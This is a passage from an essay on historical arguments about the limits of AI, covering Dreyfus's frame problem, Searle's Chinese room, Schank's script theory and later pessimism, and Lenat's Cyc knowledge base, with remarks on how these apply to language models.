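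Philosophers usually use the term "frame problem" more broadly. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defined it as the difficulty of explaining how a system that doesn't rely on magic can be "adaptively sensitive to context-dependent relevance". A program might store millions of facts, of which perhaps twenty bear on Jane and the kite. Checking every fact takes too long. The programmer can add rules for ignoring irrelevant facts, but then the program has to work out which of those rules are relevant.

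Dreyfus noted that such a program takes longer to find relevant information as it stores more, whereas people usually recall what is relevant more easily as they learn more about a situation.

Dreyfus illustrated the problem with the example of a baseball manager who has a computer full of statistics. Late in a game, the manager replaces one batter with another, who hits a home run and wins the game. The team's owner complains that the second batter had the lower average. The manager replies that the second batter had the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner answers that he also had the lower average against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. More statistics would only prolong the argument. The manager needs a sense of which statistics matter that day, and Dreyfus thought this came only from experience.

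This is a serious difficulty for any program that searches through separate statements, and Bar-Hillel, who worried about the size of the encyclopedia, had not raised it. Dreyfus argued that even a complete encyclopedia would be little use without a way to find the relevant entry. But experience can also come from training, so the example does not show that a machine could never acquire the manager's judgment.

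### How the programmers replied

Papert had attacked Dreyfus's early work before the script programs existed. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) wrote that Dreyfus got most of his facts wrong and that he called programs impossible when a beginner could write them. He also accused Dreyfus of making a mistake in logic by concluding that no algorithm could do something because Dreyfus could not imagine how one might.

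This complaint is fair against any argument that infers impossibility from present failure alone. It has less force against the later kite argument, which gives a specific reason why the rules will fail to cover some cases.

Dreyfus had said he would count a computer as intelligent only if it could summarize a short story, and Schank claimed to have met the challenge with a program that extracted the number of deaths from newspaper reports of accidents. Dreyfus answered that everyone knows beforehand what matters in an accident report, whereas what matters in a short story depends on the story. For example, a passenger thanking a bus driver is usually not worth mentioning, but it could be crucial if he has never thanked anyone before.

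Dreyfus had the stronger argument in that exchange, but Schank's other reply was more promising. He hoped to build a program that would learn as a child does, so that people would not have to "spoon-feed" it, though this might have to wait for machines with working eyes and hands. Dreyfus called this an evasion, because he thought children learn details only against a background of bodily skills they already have. But if a machine could learn that background, nobody would need to write it down, and the regress of exceptions would not arise.

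The most common reply was to ask what else common sense could be if it isn't stored as symbols and rules. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, Newell and Simon said the main evidence for their hypothesis was the lack of any specific competing account of intelligence. For years Dreyfus had no good answer. He and his brother suggested the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, but he later admitted this was unconvincing because nobody had found anything like holograms in the brain.

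### What Dreyfus made of neural networks

The revival of neural networks in the 1980s gave Dreyfus an alternative to symbolic programs, since a network can learn the right responses to situations without storing any rules. He was especially interested in NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting points and found no consistent set of higher-level features across the trained networks. Dreyfus took this as support for his view that a skill does not require a theory of the subject.

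Dreyfus also doubted that neural networks would succeed, writing in 1992 that connectionism was probably "getting its deserved chance to fail". His main worry was generalization. A network has to extend a limited set of examples to new cases as people would, and there are countless other ways to extend them.

Dreyfus illustrated this with a story, for which he gave no source, about an army project to train a neural network to detect tanks in a forest. The network did well on the first set of photographs, including ones it hadn't seen before, but failed on a new set. The first photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Designers could prevent such mistakes by restricting what a network could learn, but Dreyfus argued that the common sense would then be the designers' rather than the network's.

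Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a signal of how well it is doing. One such program had played hundreds of thousands of backgammon games against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. He called this a small step in the right direction. Everyday life, though, has no score to learn from, and the number of combinations of features that might matter grows exponentially.

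He then called substantial progress toward AI modeled on the brain "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future, because too little was known about the brain and computers had too little memory. This prediction was a judgment about the science and hardware of 1992 and did not depend on the regress of exceptions. It was reasonable for the next ten years, but computer memory kept growing, and ignorance of the brain is an obstacle only if a learning machine has to copy the brain closely.

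Dreyfus also criticized programs that his own ideas had inspired. Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT wrote two programs that played computer games by responding directly to the current situation, without building an internal model of it. Dreyfus liked the approach but objected that the programmers had chosen in advance which features could be relevant. He returned to the subject in a 2007 paper on "Heideggerian AI". Salay reports that he later thought the frame problem was still fatal to most AI projects and would disappear only when researchers stopped explaining thought in terms of internal representations. She considers this view too hasty.

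Dreyfus nevertheless said of the original dispute in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over", according to the wiki article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. He had reason to think so about hand-written rules. Whether he was right about machines in general depends on a second claim, which he often didn't distinguish from his claim about rules.

The first claim is that nobody can write common sense down as rules. This would rule out a script program but not a learning machine. The second is that nothing can have common sense without something like a human body and upbringing. This would rule out a computer that learns only from text, however well it learns.

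Dreyfus supported the second claim mostly with examples. He wrote that to understand what a chair is, one has to know how people get tired and how their knees bend. He also discussed a pair of sentences about Mary, who sees a dog in a window. If she wants "it", the word refers to the dog, but if she presses her nose up against "it", the word refers to the window. Dreyfus thought that readers understand this by imagining themselves in front of the glass.

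His opponents cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved through the world. He was right, so her case does not show that a machine without a body could do the same. But a person can evidently acquire common sense without sight or much use of the hands, which makes it harder to say which parts of having a body are essential. Dreyfus also suggested that Madeleine had learned by telling apart many imagined cases rather than by building up a theory, and a network learns in a similar way.

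### The Chinese room

Searle's argument does not depend on any gap in a program's knowledge. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he used Schank's work as his example because he knew it best. He began with two versions of the hamburger story. In one, the hamburger is burnt and the man storms out without paying. In the other, he is pleased with it and leaves a large tip. People can tell whether he ate the hamburger even though this is never stated, and so could Schank's program.

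Searle argued against a view he called "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands a story and that the program explains how people understand it. He was careful not to attribute this view to Schank. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes. He follows the rules to produce more Chinese characters, which he passes back out. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he passes out "answers" and the English rules "the program".

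Suppose the rules are so good that Searle's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of the story. Yet he has done everything a computer running the program would do, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. In his terms, the program has syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

If Searle is right that his room gives perfect answers without any understanding, his argument undermines the test that the builders of story programs had adopted. An MIT memo that applied Charniak's model of children's stories had defined understanding as the ability to answer questions.

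Searle had tried the example on AI researchers and labeled their replies by where he had heard them. According to the systems reply, which came from Berkeley, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese.

Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Some defenders replied that the man would contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if taking in information and giving it out were enough for a mind, we would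 have to say that stomachs understand.

Searle's answer to the systems reply is less decisive than he thought. A process inside a person may have properties that the person lacks, and Searle assumes the point in dispute when he says that the Chinese system knows only squiggles. It is also hard to trust our intuitions about what would be going on in someone who had memorized the whole program. A patient person might memorize SAM's restaurant script, but nobody could memorize a program that answered like a native speaker on any subject. Searle made a stronger point when he complained that supporters of the systems reply had given no reason to think that the system understood, apart from its good answers.

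The robot reply, which came from Yale, is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle first noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the legs, but he does not know this and is still only matching shapes.

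Dreyfus and Searle disagreed about the importance of a body. Dreyfus thought a machine would need something like one to acquire common sense, while Searle thought a robot body would add no understanding if a program controlled it.

Another reply, from Berkeley and MIT, anticipated neural networks by supposing that the program simulates every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responded by replacing the neurons with water pipes and having the man open and close valves according to the rules. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He held that understanding depends on the physical powers of the brain, which a simulation does not reproduce, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet. The comparison is not conclusive, because a simulated calculation does give the actual sum, though Searle would say that the computer does not understand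 what the sum means.

Searle allowed that nonliving things could understand. He saw brains as machines that think, and he held that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too, as might Martians made of different stuff. But he did not specify which powers matter, so his argument offers no way to tell whether a given machine has them.

The Chinese room therefore sets no limit on what programs can do, and gives no reason to think capable ones are far off. Searle assumes from the start that the program's answers are as good as a person's. Human-level AI might arrive next year and still understand nothing in his sense. Anyone who cites the Chinese room to show that human-level AI is far off must also assume that doing what people do requires understanding. But Searle's own example assumes that at least one human task, answering questions about stories, can be done without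 it.

### The arguments applied to language models

Searle died in September 2025, and two months later Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) used the Chinese room to distinguish what current AI does from human thought. Both Searle's argument and the systems reply apply to language models with little change. A language model runs as a program on an ordinary computer, so a person with enough time and paper could carry out its calculations by hand without understanding the language. The argument still applies even though the model learned its numbers from examples, because it concerns what happens when a program runs, whatever the program's origin.

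Dreyfus's argument needs more revision. He died in 2017, before tools like ChatGPT were widely available. Martin and Williams (2025) consider how his critique relates to such tools in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*. Their subtitle mentions "extended-mind cyborgs", a reference to the idea that tools can become part of a person's thinking. On this view, a person who uses ChatGPT brings the body and upbringing that the program lacks.

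The frame problem has lasted longer than the programs that made it famous, at least as a question about minds. In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) raises it against predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its sensory input. He argues that some of the difficulties look worse for this theory than for others.

However, the regress of exceptions has lost most of its force as an objection to what computers can do. Nobody writes rules about cookies and marbles for a language model, and today's chatbots can easily tell you that the waitress walked forward and the customer ate with his mouth. Dreyfus had said that a program needed such answers to have any understanding, but he did not say they were sufficient. His claim about the body remains, and the test of it is how far a machine can get by learning from what people with bodies have written.

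## Roger Schank's case that thinking machines are not near

Unlike Dreyfus and Searle, Schank started out as an optimist. In *AI?*, Schank (2008) recalled telling reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime. He wrote that this had seemed a safe answer because nobody could ever tell him he was wrong. By 2008 he no longer expected such machines in his own lifetime or his grandson's.

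In the years between, psychologists found a flaw in Schank's theory of scripts, and he learned how much work it takes to turn a research program into something a customer can use.

### Seven experiments on scripts

*Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) reports seven experiments, mostly on Stanford students, that tested whether people have anything like a restaurant script in their heads.

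In the first, 161 students each listed about twenty things that people do in one of five situations, such as visiting a doctor or eating at a fancy restaurant. The 33 students who wrote about the restaurant listed 730 actions in total, only four of which were mentioned by just one student. The wording of the task mattered, because when the researchers asked instead for a completely ordinary, boring story, students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures.

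Another 30 students read ten stories about routines and marked where one part ended and the next began. They mostly chose the same places. In the restaurant story, 20 of the 30 put a break between David sitting down and the waitress coming over. This fits Schank and Abelson's division of the script into scenes.

People also seem to remember the usual order of events. Twelve students studied routines written on decks of cards, with a few actions out of their usual order. The researchers then shuffled the cards, and the students tried to restore the order they had seen. They returned a card to exactly the right position half the time if it had been in its usual place, but only 18% of the time if it had not. On average, they put the misplaced cards about halfway between where they had seen them and where they normally belong.

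In the last experiment, 24 students read stories in which something interrupted the routine. They recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the routine actions and 32% of the irrelevant details. Schank's theory easily explains this, because a reader who already knows the script needs to remember only the departures from it.

The evidence from reading times was weaker. If each action in a script prepares the reader for those that follow, people should read a sentence faster when the story has skipped fewer actions before it. The 54 students in this experiment took 2.60 seconds to read a sentence about the next action, 2.73 seconds when the story had skipped one action and 2.68 seconds when it had skipped two. They read slightly faster when the story skipped nothing, but their reading times did not rise steadily with the number of skipped actions.

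Stories with a shared routine produced the results that caused trouble for Schank. Students read 18 short stories, which might include one about John visiting a doctor, one about Bill visiting a dentist and one about Harry visiting a chiropractor. Each story left out most of the twenty or so steps in such a visit, and different stories left out different steps. For instance, John checks in with a receptionist, but Bill's story doesn't mention one.

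Twenty minutes later, 18 students wrote down what they remembered. When they had read only one story based on a routine, 19% of the actions they recalled belonged to the routine but had not been in the story. The figure was 31% when they had read two such stories and 28% when they had read three.

In a similar experiment, 45 other students rated each sentence from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). The table gives their average ratings.

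| Stories read from the same routine | Sentences from the story | Steps the story left out | False sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Two | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| Three | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

The first row supports scripts. Students half-remembered steps the story had not mentioned, much as SAM added unstated events to its record of a story. The increase in the third column is harder to explain. Reading about John's receptionist made students more confident that they had also read about one in Bill's story. If the mind kept a separate, completed copy of the script for each visit, the doctor story should not affect memory of the dentist story.

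Bower and colleagues therefore preferred a model in which each story leaves a record of its own sentences and also activates the steps of a general script for visiting a health professional. Later, a reader can tell that the check-in step was recently activated, but not which story activated it.

Some of the confusions involved sentences with almost nothing in common. A nurse who checks a patient's blood pressure and a dental hygienist who X-rays a patient's teeth are alike only in doing preliminary work before the doctor or dentist arrives. For unstated steps like these, the average rating rose from 2.73 to 4.73 when students had read more than one story based on the same routine. This figure is less reliable than the others because the researchers noticed this group of sentences only after collecting the data and had not balanced the materials for it.

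They considered scripts a powerful idea but listed several problems with it. If people understand new situations only through scripts they already have, it is unclear how they could learn a new one. It is also unclear where they would store a new fact. Someone who hears at a lecture that saccharin is harmful needs to remember it in a café, so storing it in the lecture script would be little use. Scripts can also interact. Two businessmen might play chess over dinner on a train while negotiating a contract, and one might lose on purpose to help the deal along.

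### Why there may be no dentist script

Schank replied in *Language and Memory* (1980). The confusions did not surprise him, since most people have experienced them, but his theory could not explain them. He had always thought of scripts as rooted in particular kinds of experience, with one for visits to the dentist and another for visits to the doctor. He could have added a script for health care visits in general, but people might also confuse a visit to the dentist with one to an accountant. He thought AI researchers had missed the problem because their programs remembered too little to confuse one memory with another.

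Schank concluded that "there is no dentist script in memory at all", at least not as a ready-made list of events. People put one together when they need it, out of more general pieces that he called memory organization packets, or MOPs. A packet groups experiences with a similar structure, which people use to predict what will happen next.

Schank described five packets that contribute to a visit to the doctor. One concerns visits to a professional's office and supplies the waiting room. Another concerns contracts and supplies the bill and the knowledge that a patient who doesn't pay may end up in court. The other three cover finding a service provider, using the service and fixing a problem. The doctor script is reduced to what only doctors do, and it fills a gap in the middle of the office visit that a dentist's work could also fill.

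He illustrated the effect on memory with a bad trip to the dentist. The patient reads a copy of *Newsweek* with holes in all the pictures. The dentist cleans his teeth, pokes him in the eye with the drill and, after the patient yells at him, doesn't charge for the visit. Over time, the magazine joins the patient's other memories of waiting rooms and loses its connection to the dentist, so he may later remember the holes without knowing whose waiting room he was in. The injury stays with his memories of dental treatment because he used what he knew about treatment to make sense of it.

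Schank saw these errors as a side effect of a useful ability. Someone who files experiences under general headings can apply a lesson from the doctor's office at the lawyer's. Schank knew a Boston restaurant, Legal Seafood, where customers paid before eating. Another restaurant with the same rule would remind him of it, and he could use that single experience to predict what would happen next. He believed that understanding something new meant being reminded of the closest thing one had already experienced.

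Memory organization packets explain the experiments better than separate scripts do, but they are much harder to program. A programmer could write SAM's restaurant script in advance. By 1980, Schank's own theory required a machine that learns, one that accumulates experiences and sorts them by the similarities that will matter later, even though nobody can know beforehand which those will be. Schank called this one of the most formidable tasks facing anyone, or anything, that tries to understand. Dreyfus had made much the same point when he asked how a program could tell a birthday party from a beauty contest.

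Schank ended the paper by saying that he saw no way to build intelligent machines except by modelling people. He reasoned that even the apparent flaws of the human mind serve a purpose, as the confusions about dentists suggest. But the usefulness of a flaw in people does not show that every intelligent machine must share the human design, and Schank's later pessimism depends heavily on the assumption that it must.

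### Thirty person-years for bank messages

While Schank was revising the theory, his students were trying to make the programs handle more stories. *Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991) describes what happened. Schank had moved to Northwestern University, where his new institute built educational software, and people who saw the software kept asking him the question in the title. He thought each of them had one of four ideas of AI in mind.

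He called the first view the magic bullet, the idea that if a machine connects enough things to each other efficiently, intelligence will emerge without anyone having to represent knowledge explicitly. He attributed this view to venture capitalists, strangers who wrote him letters, and "possibly some connectionists".

The second came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Companies sold these with an "inference engine", the part that applies the rules, and customers came to believe the engine was the AI. Schank said inference engines were fairly simple software, and that the real work was finding out what the experts knew and organizing it.

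On the third view, which he named "gee whiz", AI is whatever people didn't think a machine could do, so a chess program counts as AI until people get used to it.

Schank held the fourth view, that real AI means a machine that learns. He thought a program that doesn't change with experience seems stupid, just as a dog does when it keeps making the same mistake. He accepted that, by this standard, nobody had yet built any AI.

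Schank supported his argument with the history of his own programs. In 1978 his group followed SAM with FRUMP, which read news stories much faster by looking only for the gist and drawing fewer inferences. It covered roughly fifty subjects and succeeded on about 75% of the stories within them. That was far better than SAM, though the figure excludes stories on other subjects.

The branch of the Defense Department that had paid for FRUMP wanted to use it, so Schank had to hire people to add more knowledge about the domains. After a year, the program was only slightly more reliable, and the sponsor was annoyed.

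In the 1980s Schank founded a company, Cognitive Systems, to turn FRUMP into a product. The company instead built ATRANS, which read the messages that banks send each other about international money transfers. These messages are all very similar in content, so the task was far narrower than reading the news. ATRANS still took about thirty person-years to build, on top of the earlier work on SAM and FRUMP. The programmers spent much of their time on details such as the abbreviations of bank names, and wondered, like Schank's visitors, where the AI was. The program worked, and several international banks used it.

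Schank's answer to the question was "it's in the size". A program that handles a few examples proves little, because a programmer can prepare for each of them. By his count, Winograd's program about toy blocks worked on 31 sentences, and anyone could match 31 sentences to 31 responses in a day. People admired the program because they believed its method would extend to many more sentences, which Schank had doubted from the start. He also warned that the work grows faster than the number of examples. In his experience, a program for fifty examples is more than ten times the size of a program for five, while outsiders imagine it is at most twice the size.

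FRUMP and ATRANS are some of the best evidence that hand-written methods are limited, because the figures come from someone who wanted the methods to succeed. If each of FRUMP's fifty domains had needed as much work as the bank messages, the total would have been 1,500 person-years. A large company could have paid for that and would still have had a program that understood only fifty subjects. But this estimate covers only the work of writing knowledge down by hand, so it is little help in predicting how long it would take to build a machine that learns, which by Schank's own definition was the only real AI.

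### From "in my lifetime" to "not any time soon"

By 2008 Schank had a further reason for doubt: people mostly do not know how they do what they do. They speak correctly without being able to say how, and they make decisions unconsciously and work out their reasons afterwards. He asked how researchers could imitate something that people cannot describe. He thought expert systems had failed because they relied on what specialists could state as rules. Like Dreyfus, he noted that such programs slow down as they are given more knowledge, while people speed up.

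Schank still expected useful machines. Such a machine might know every shipping accident that had ever happened and why, though it would make a lousy companion. He allowed that "a new kind of machine intelligence" might one day be smarter than people, but he thought this was a very long way off.

In a 2014 essay for Edge, Schank went further and declared AI dead. He wrote that no computer starts out knowing nothing and gradually improves by interacting with people, and that this "really isn't possible". His only support for the impossibility was the observation that children have their own wants and ask their own questions.

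His best-known statement came a year later in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (Schank, 2015), where he wrote that machines cannot think and "are not going to think any time soon". He said there were two ways to work on AI, copying humans or doing very fast computing based on statistics, and that the second was in fashion.

His example of the second was Watson, an IBM program that had competed on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. In Schank's account, a human contestant answered that Eyser was missing an arm. Watson then answered "What is a leg?" and lost, because the oddity was that the leg was missing. Schank argued that Watson knew the names of body parts but did not know what an oddity was, and that it could not have said why a disabled person would compete in the Olympics. He held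 that intelligence requires knowing why things happen, what emotions they stir up and what their consequences might be.

The human contestant was also wrong, but his answer, unlike Watson's, shows that he knew what sort of thing would be odd in a gymnast. Still, one mistake by one program is very little evidence about statistical methods in general.

Schank was building a program that would tell a person the right story at the right time, as a good friend might. His team had recorded thousands of stories told by experts on subjects such as medicine and defense. Each story needed an index describing the points it made, the goals of the people in it and the problems they met. "Only people can do this," Schank wrote of the indexing. The computer could match one index to another and find an excellent story, but it didn't know what it was saying. He considered the program AI but not a thinking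 machine.

He then asked why nobody had a robot servant, since everyone wants one. Such a robot would have to understand remarks like "Robot, you overcooked that again". It would need to work out which dish the speaker means, remember the earlier occasion, realize that the speaker is annoyed and cook the dish differently next time. Schank said that researchers were nowhere near building such a machine.

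*Addressing the AI Hype*, a blog post, reproduces ten questions that Schank thought any person could easily answer and no computer could answer well. In one of them, you invite a friend to dinner and he tells you that he has just ordered pizza. What will he eat, will he use a knife and fork, and why won't he change his plans? Like Charniak's question about Jane and the kite, this one relies on knowledge it doesn't state, in this case that people eat what they order. Schank was careful here not to claim that computers would never answer such questions, and said he hoped they would.

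Schank also attributed the delay partly to money. In an interview with Faggella (2015), *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI*, he said that in the 1980s he had not foreseen how exaggerated promises would lead to a collapse in funding. Companies such as Google had no commercial reason to build a machine that learns as people do. The delay is therefore partly due to what people chose to fund, which can change much faster than our understanding of the mind.

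### Are there only two routes?

Schank never set his argument out formally, but the essays suggest the following version.

1. A thinking machine must understand why things happen, anticipate consequences and learn from experience.
2. There are two ways to build AI: copying how people think, and fast statistical computing.
3. Fast statistical computing does not produce understanding, however useful the results.
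4. Copying people requires knowing how the mind works. We know little about this, people cannot tell us, and few researchers have the funding to find out.
5. Therefore neither way will produce a thinking machine soon.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the fourth premise is plausible, but the second and third are weaker. Language models use fast statistical computing, but they are trained largely to imitate what people have written, so they copy what people do without anyone having to discover how people do it. If this is a third route, the second premise is false. If it is a kind of statistical computing, the third premise has to cover it, but Schank's evidence for that premise was Watson, keyword search and chess programs.

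He could have replied that a language model has no idea what it is doing either. That reply would be close to Searle's argument, which sets no limit on what a program can do. But Schank meant his examples as things that machines would fail at, and machines can now do several of them. Today's language models easily answer the question about the pizza. They can also read the transcript of an expert's story and list its points, goals and problems, the indexing he reserved for people.

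The robot is a better example, because it also has to move around a kitchen without breaking things and learn from complaints. The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed after training, so a conversation doesn't change them. A system built around the model can keep notes and consult them later, which may be enough to stop it overcooking the same dish. Schank wanted more than this. He described intelligence to Faggella as "getting smarter with every interaction", and in his theory of memory, each new experience reorganized the old ones.

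Schank died in January 2023 at 76, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*. He was right that machines as smart as people would not arrive in his lifetime. His forecast for his grandson's lifetime covers several more decades, and his second and third premises would have to remain true throughout for it to be correct.

Roger Schank's own 1991 remarks about size give a reason to doubt his case. He described a colleague at Yale in the 1970s whose program recognized the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with a stored example of each number and choosing the best match. Schank decided at the time that this was not AI, because the method would need hundreds of thousands of stored examples to handle any word. He thought the program needed a theory of how people understand language. By 1991 he admitted that a program that stored and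 compared all the words of English was conceivable, and this bothered him.

Schank also said that an AI program could be based on either a theory or an algorithm, as long as it was likely to scale up. Using an algorithm does not require anyone to understand the mind. He added that once a program is big enough, it no longer matters whether it counts as AI. His example was chess, which programs sold in toy shops played by brute-force search. He still denied that such programs revealed anything about solving problems in general, so he did not support the scaling hypothesis. But he had accepted that a method he considered unintelligent could succeed through size alone, and in 2015 he gave no reason why this should happen in chess and not in language.

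He also wrote that size is "at the core of human intelligence". A grandfather with three stories can easily choose which to tell, while someone with thousands needs a clever way to find the right one. Schank concluded that machines needed an enormous store of knowledge that they could search and change. He expected people to collect and index that knowledge, although he had already seen with ATRANS how much work this took for a single kind of bank message.

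## The case for writing common sense down: Cyc and Genesis

Douglas Lenat thought that symbolic programs had failed because they knew too little, and that people could type in the missing knowledge. He left a post at Stanford in 1984 to start this project, Cyc, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and worked on it until his death in 2023.

The idea came from two of Lenat's earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, whose history Liu (2025) traces in *Cyc*. AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It reached the prime numbers, then stopped finding interesting new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a 1981 tournament of the space-battle game Traveller (he put his own share of the credit at 60%), but it eventually stopped producing new ideas too. Lenat concluded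 that people avoid this problem because they know about so many things that they can always find a new analogy.

### The argument for a million entries

Lenat made his case with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). The paper begins with the claim that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about that task. Their best evidence was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules. One chemical formula had 42,867,912 conceivable structures. Knowledge of how atoms bond and how molecules break apart cut these to about a million, and rules for reading one further kind of measurement left a single candidate.

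Expert systems like Dendral fail badly outside their subject. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on what she knows about leaks in water pipes, and finally on hitting it. Lenat and Feigenbaum inferred that a program needs the same broad knowledge to cope with surprises.

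They did not think a program could pick this up for itself at first. People learn things close to what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing will learn almost nothing. Their plan therefore had three stages:

1. People enter a large, broad base of knowledge by hand.
2. Once the base is big enough, the program learns faster by reading.
3. When it has caught up with what humanity knows, it does research of its own.

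Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the first stage to require fewer than a million frames and to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They expected another decade of reading to give the program knowledge as broad and deep as a human's. They admitted they had only "suggestive evidence" that this could happen before the end of the century.

The figure of a million came from several rough estimates. An encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, which at 30 frames each makes 900,000. Minsky assumed four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which makes about 800,000. The agreement between these estimates is less impressive than it seems, because each depends on a guessed rate. At forty memories an hour, Minsky's total would be eight million.

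Still, the plan addressed Bar-Hillel's objection that people know infinitely many facts. The program could work out facts when it needed them by combining entries, and a million entries can form about a trillion pairs. Nobody would have to enter, for example, the fact that a room with eight chairs has more than five.

### How Cyc works

Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking for what each writer assumed readers knew. A writer might mention that smelters use up coke to turn ore into metal. A reader can infer that coke and ore are each worth less than the metal, because otherwise there would be no reason to smelt the ore. The team would enter this, then look for a more general version, in this case that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them.

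Lenat (1995) gives other examples in *CYC*. People eat only when they are awake, and they remember only the past. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in two gives two smaller lumps, but cutting a table in two does not give two smaller tables.

Cyc first stored such facts in frames, which were awkward for anything more complicated than a property of one object. For example, the fact that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio does not belong to any one of the three cities. The team moved to a form of logic. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) thought Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognized this approach.

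One of Lenat's examples shows what the logic is for. Mary pours water into a teakettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know the temperature each time. A rule like this one, in simplified notation, would help with the second pouring:

`(implies (and (isa ?K Teakettle) (contains ?K ?W) (whistlesAt ?K ?T)) (boilingAt ?W ?T))`

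The terms with question marks are variables. The rule means that if a teakettle contains some water and whistles at a certain time, the water is boiling at that time. The program can then reason as follows:

1. The story puts the water in the kettle and has the kettle whistle, so the water is boiling.
2. Boiling water is hot, and it stays hot for a while.
3. Mary pours it as soon as the kettle whistles, so the water going into the cup is hot.

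For the first pouring, the program would need to know that people use kettles to heat water, so the water they put in is usually cold.

Each of these rules has exceptions, and Cyc treats nearly all its assertions as true only by default. If the story adds that Mary forgot the kettle until the next morning, that is an argument that the water is cold. Cyc collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. Lenat's team had tried giving each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but the scheme became unmanageable because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

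Cyc also sorts its assertions into contexts, which may contradict one another. For example, you can usually see people's noses, but in total darkness you can't see anything. Other contexts cover weddings, camping trips and supermarkets, and there can even be one in which vampires exist. To move an assertion from one context to another, Cyc also has to bring along the assumptions behind it, such as that the lights are on.

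Lenat thought these contexts resembled scripts, and that Schank would have built something like Cyc long before if he had persevered. Contexts partly answer Dreyfus's objection about relevance, since a program reading about a camping trip can start with what it knows about camping, but it still has to recognize which contexts apply. Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed to "finesse" the problem of finding relevant knowledge until they had a large system to study. They would then find out what knowledge people use to narrow the search and add that too, though Dreyfus would have predicted that they would never finish adding it.

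According to Liu, Cyc's general-purpose reasoner could handle anything expressible in Cyc's logic, but it searched so slowly that the team eventually turned it off. By then Cyc had more than a thousand specialized reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem.

### What forty years of work produced

The table sets the forecast for the hand-built stage beside what the project reported later.

| Date | Size | Effort and cost to date | Source |
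|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 (forecast) | Under 1 million frames | 200 person-years, $50 million | Lenat and Feigenbaum |
| 1995 | About 1 million assertions | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million assertions | $60 million | Liu |
| 2015 | 15 million assertions | No figure | Liu |
| Early 2020s | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Liu |

A frame holds many facts, so the first row can't be compared directly with the others. The effort can be compared directly, and it was ten times the forecast.

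Lenat kept pushing back the date by which he expected Cyc to learn by reading. He first expected this in the mid-1990s. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was approaching the transition and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. Liu found that by 2001 Lenat expected volunteers on the internet to help bring Cyc to 100 million assertions by 2007, and Cyc to have learned everything humanity knows by 2011. In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc.

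Cyc never reached the reading stage. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) still described people checking each new axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base. Software helped them work faster, and Liu calculates that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. This drop might be an early sign of the acceleration Lenat had predicted, or the later assertions might just have been easier, since many probably came from business customers whose rules were already written down.

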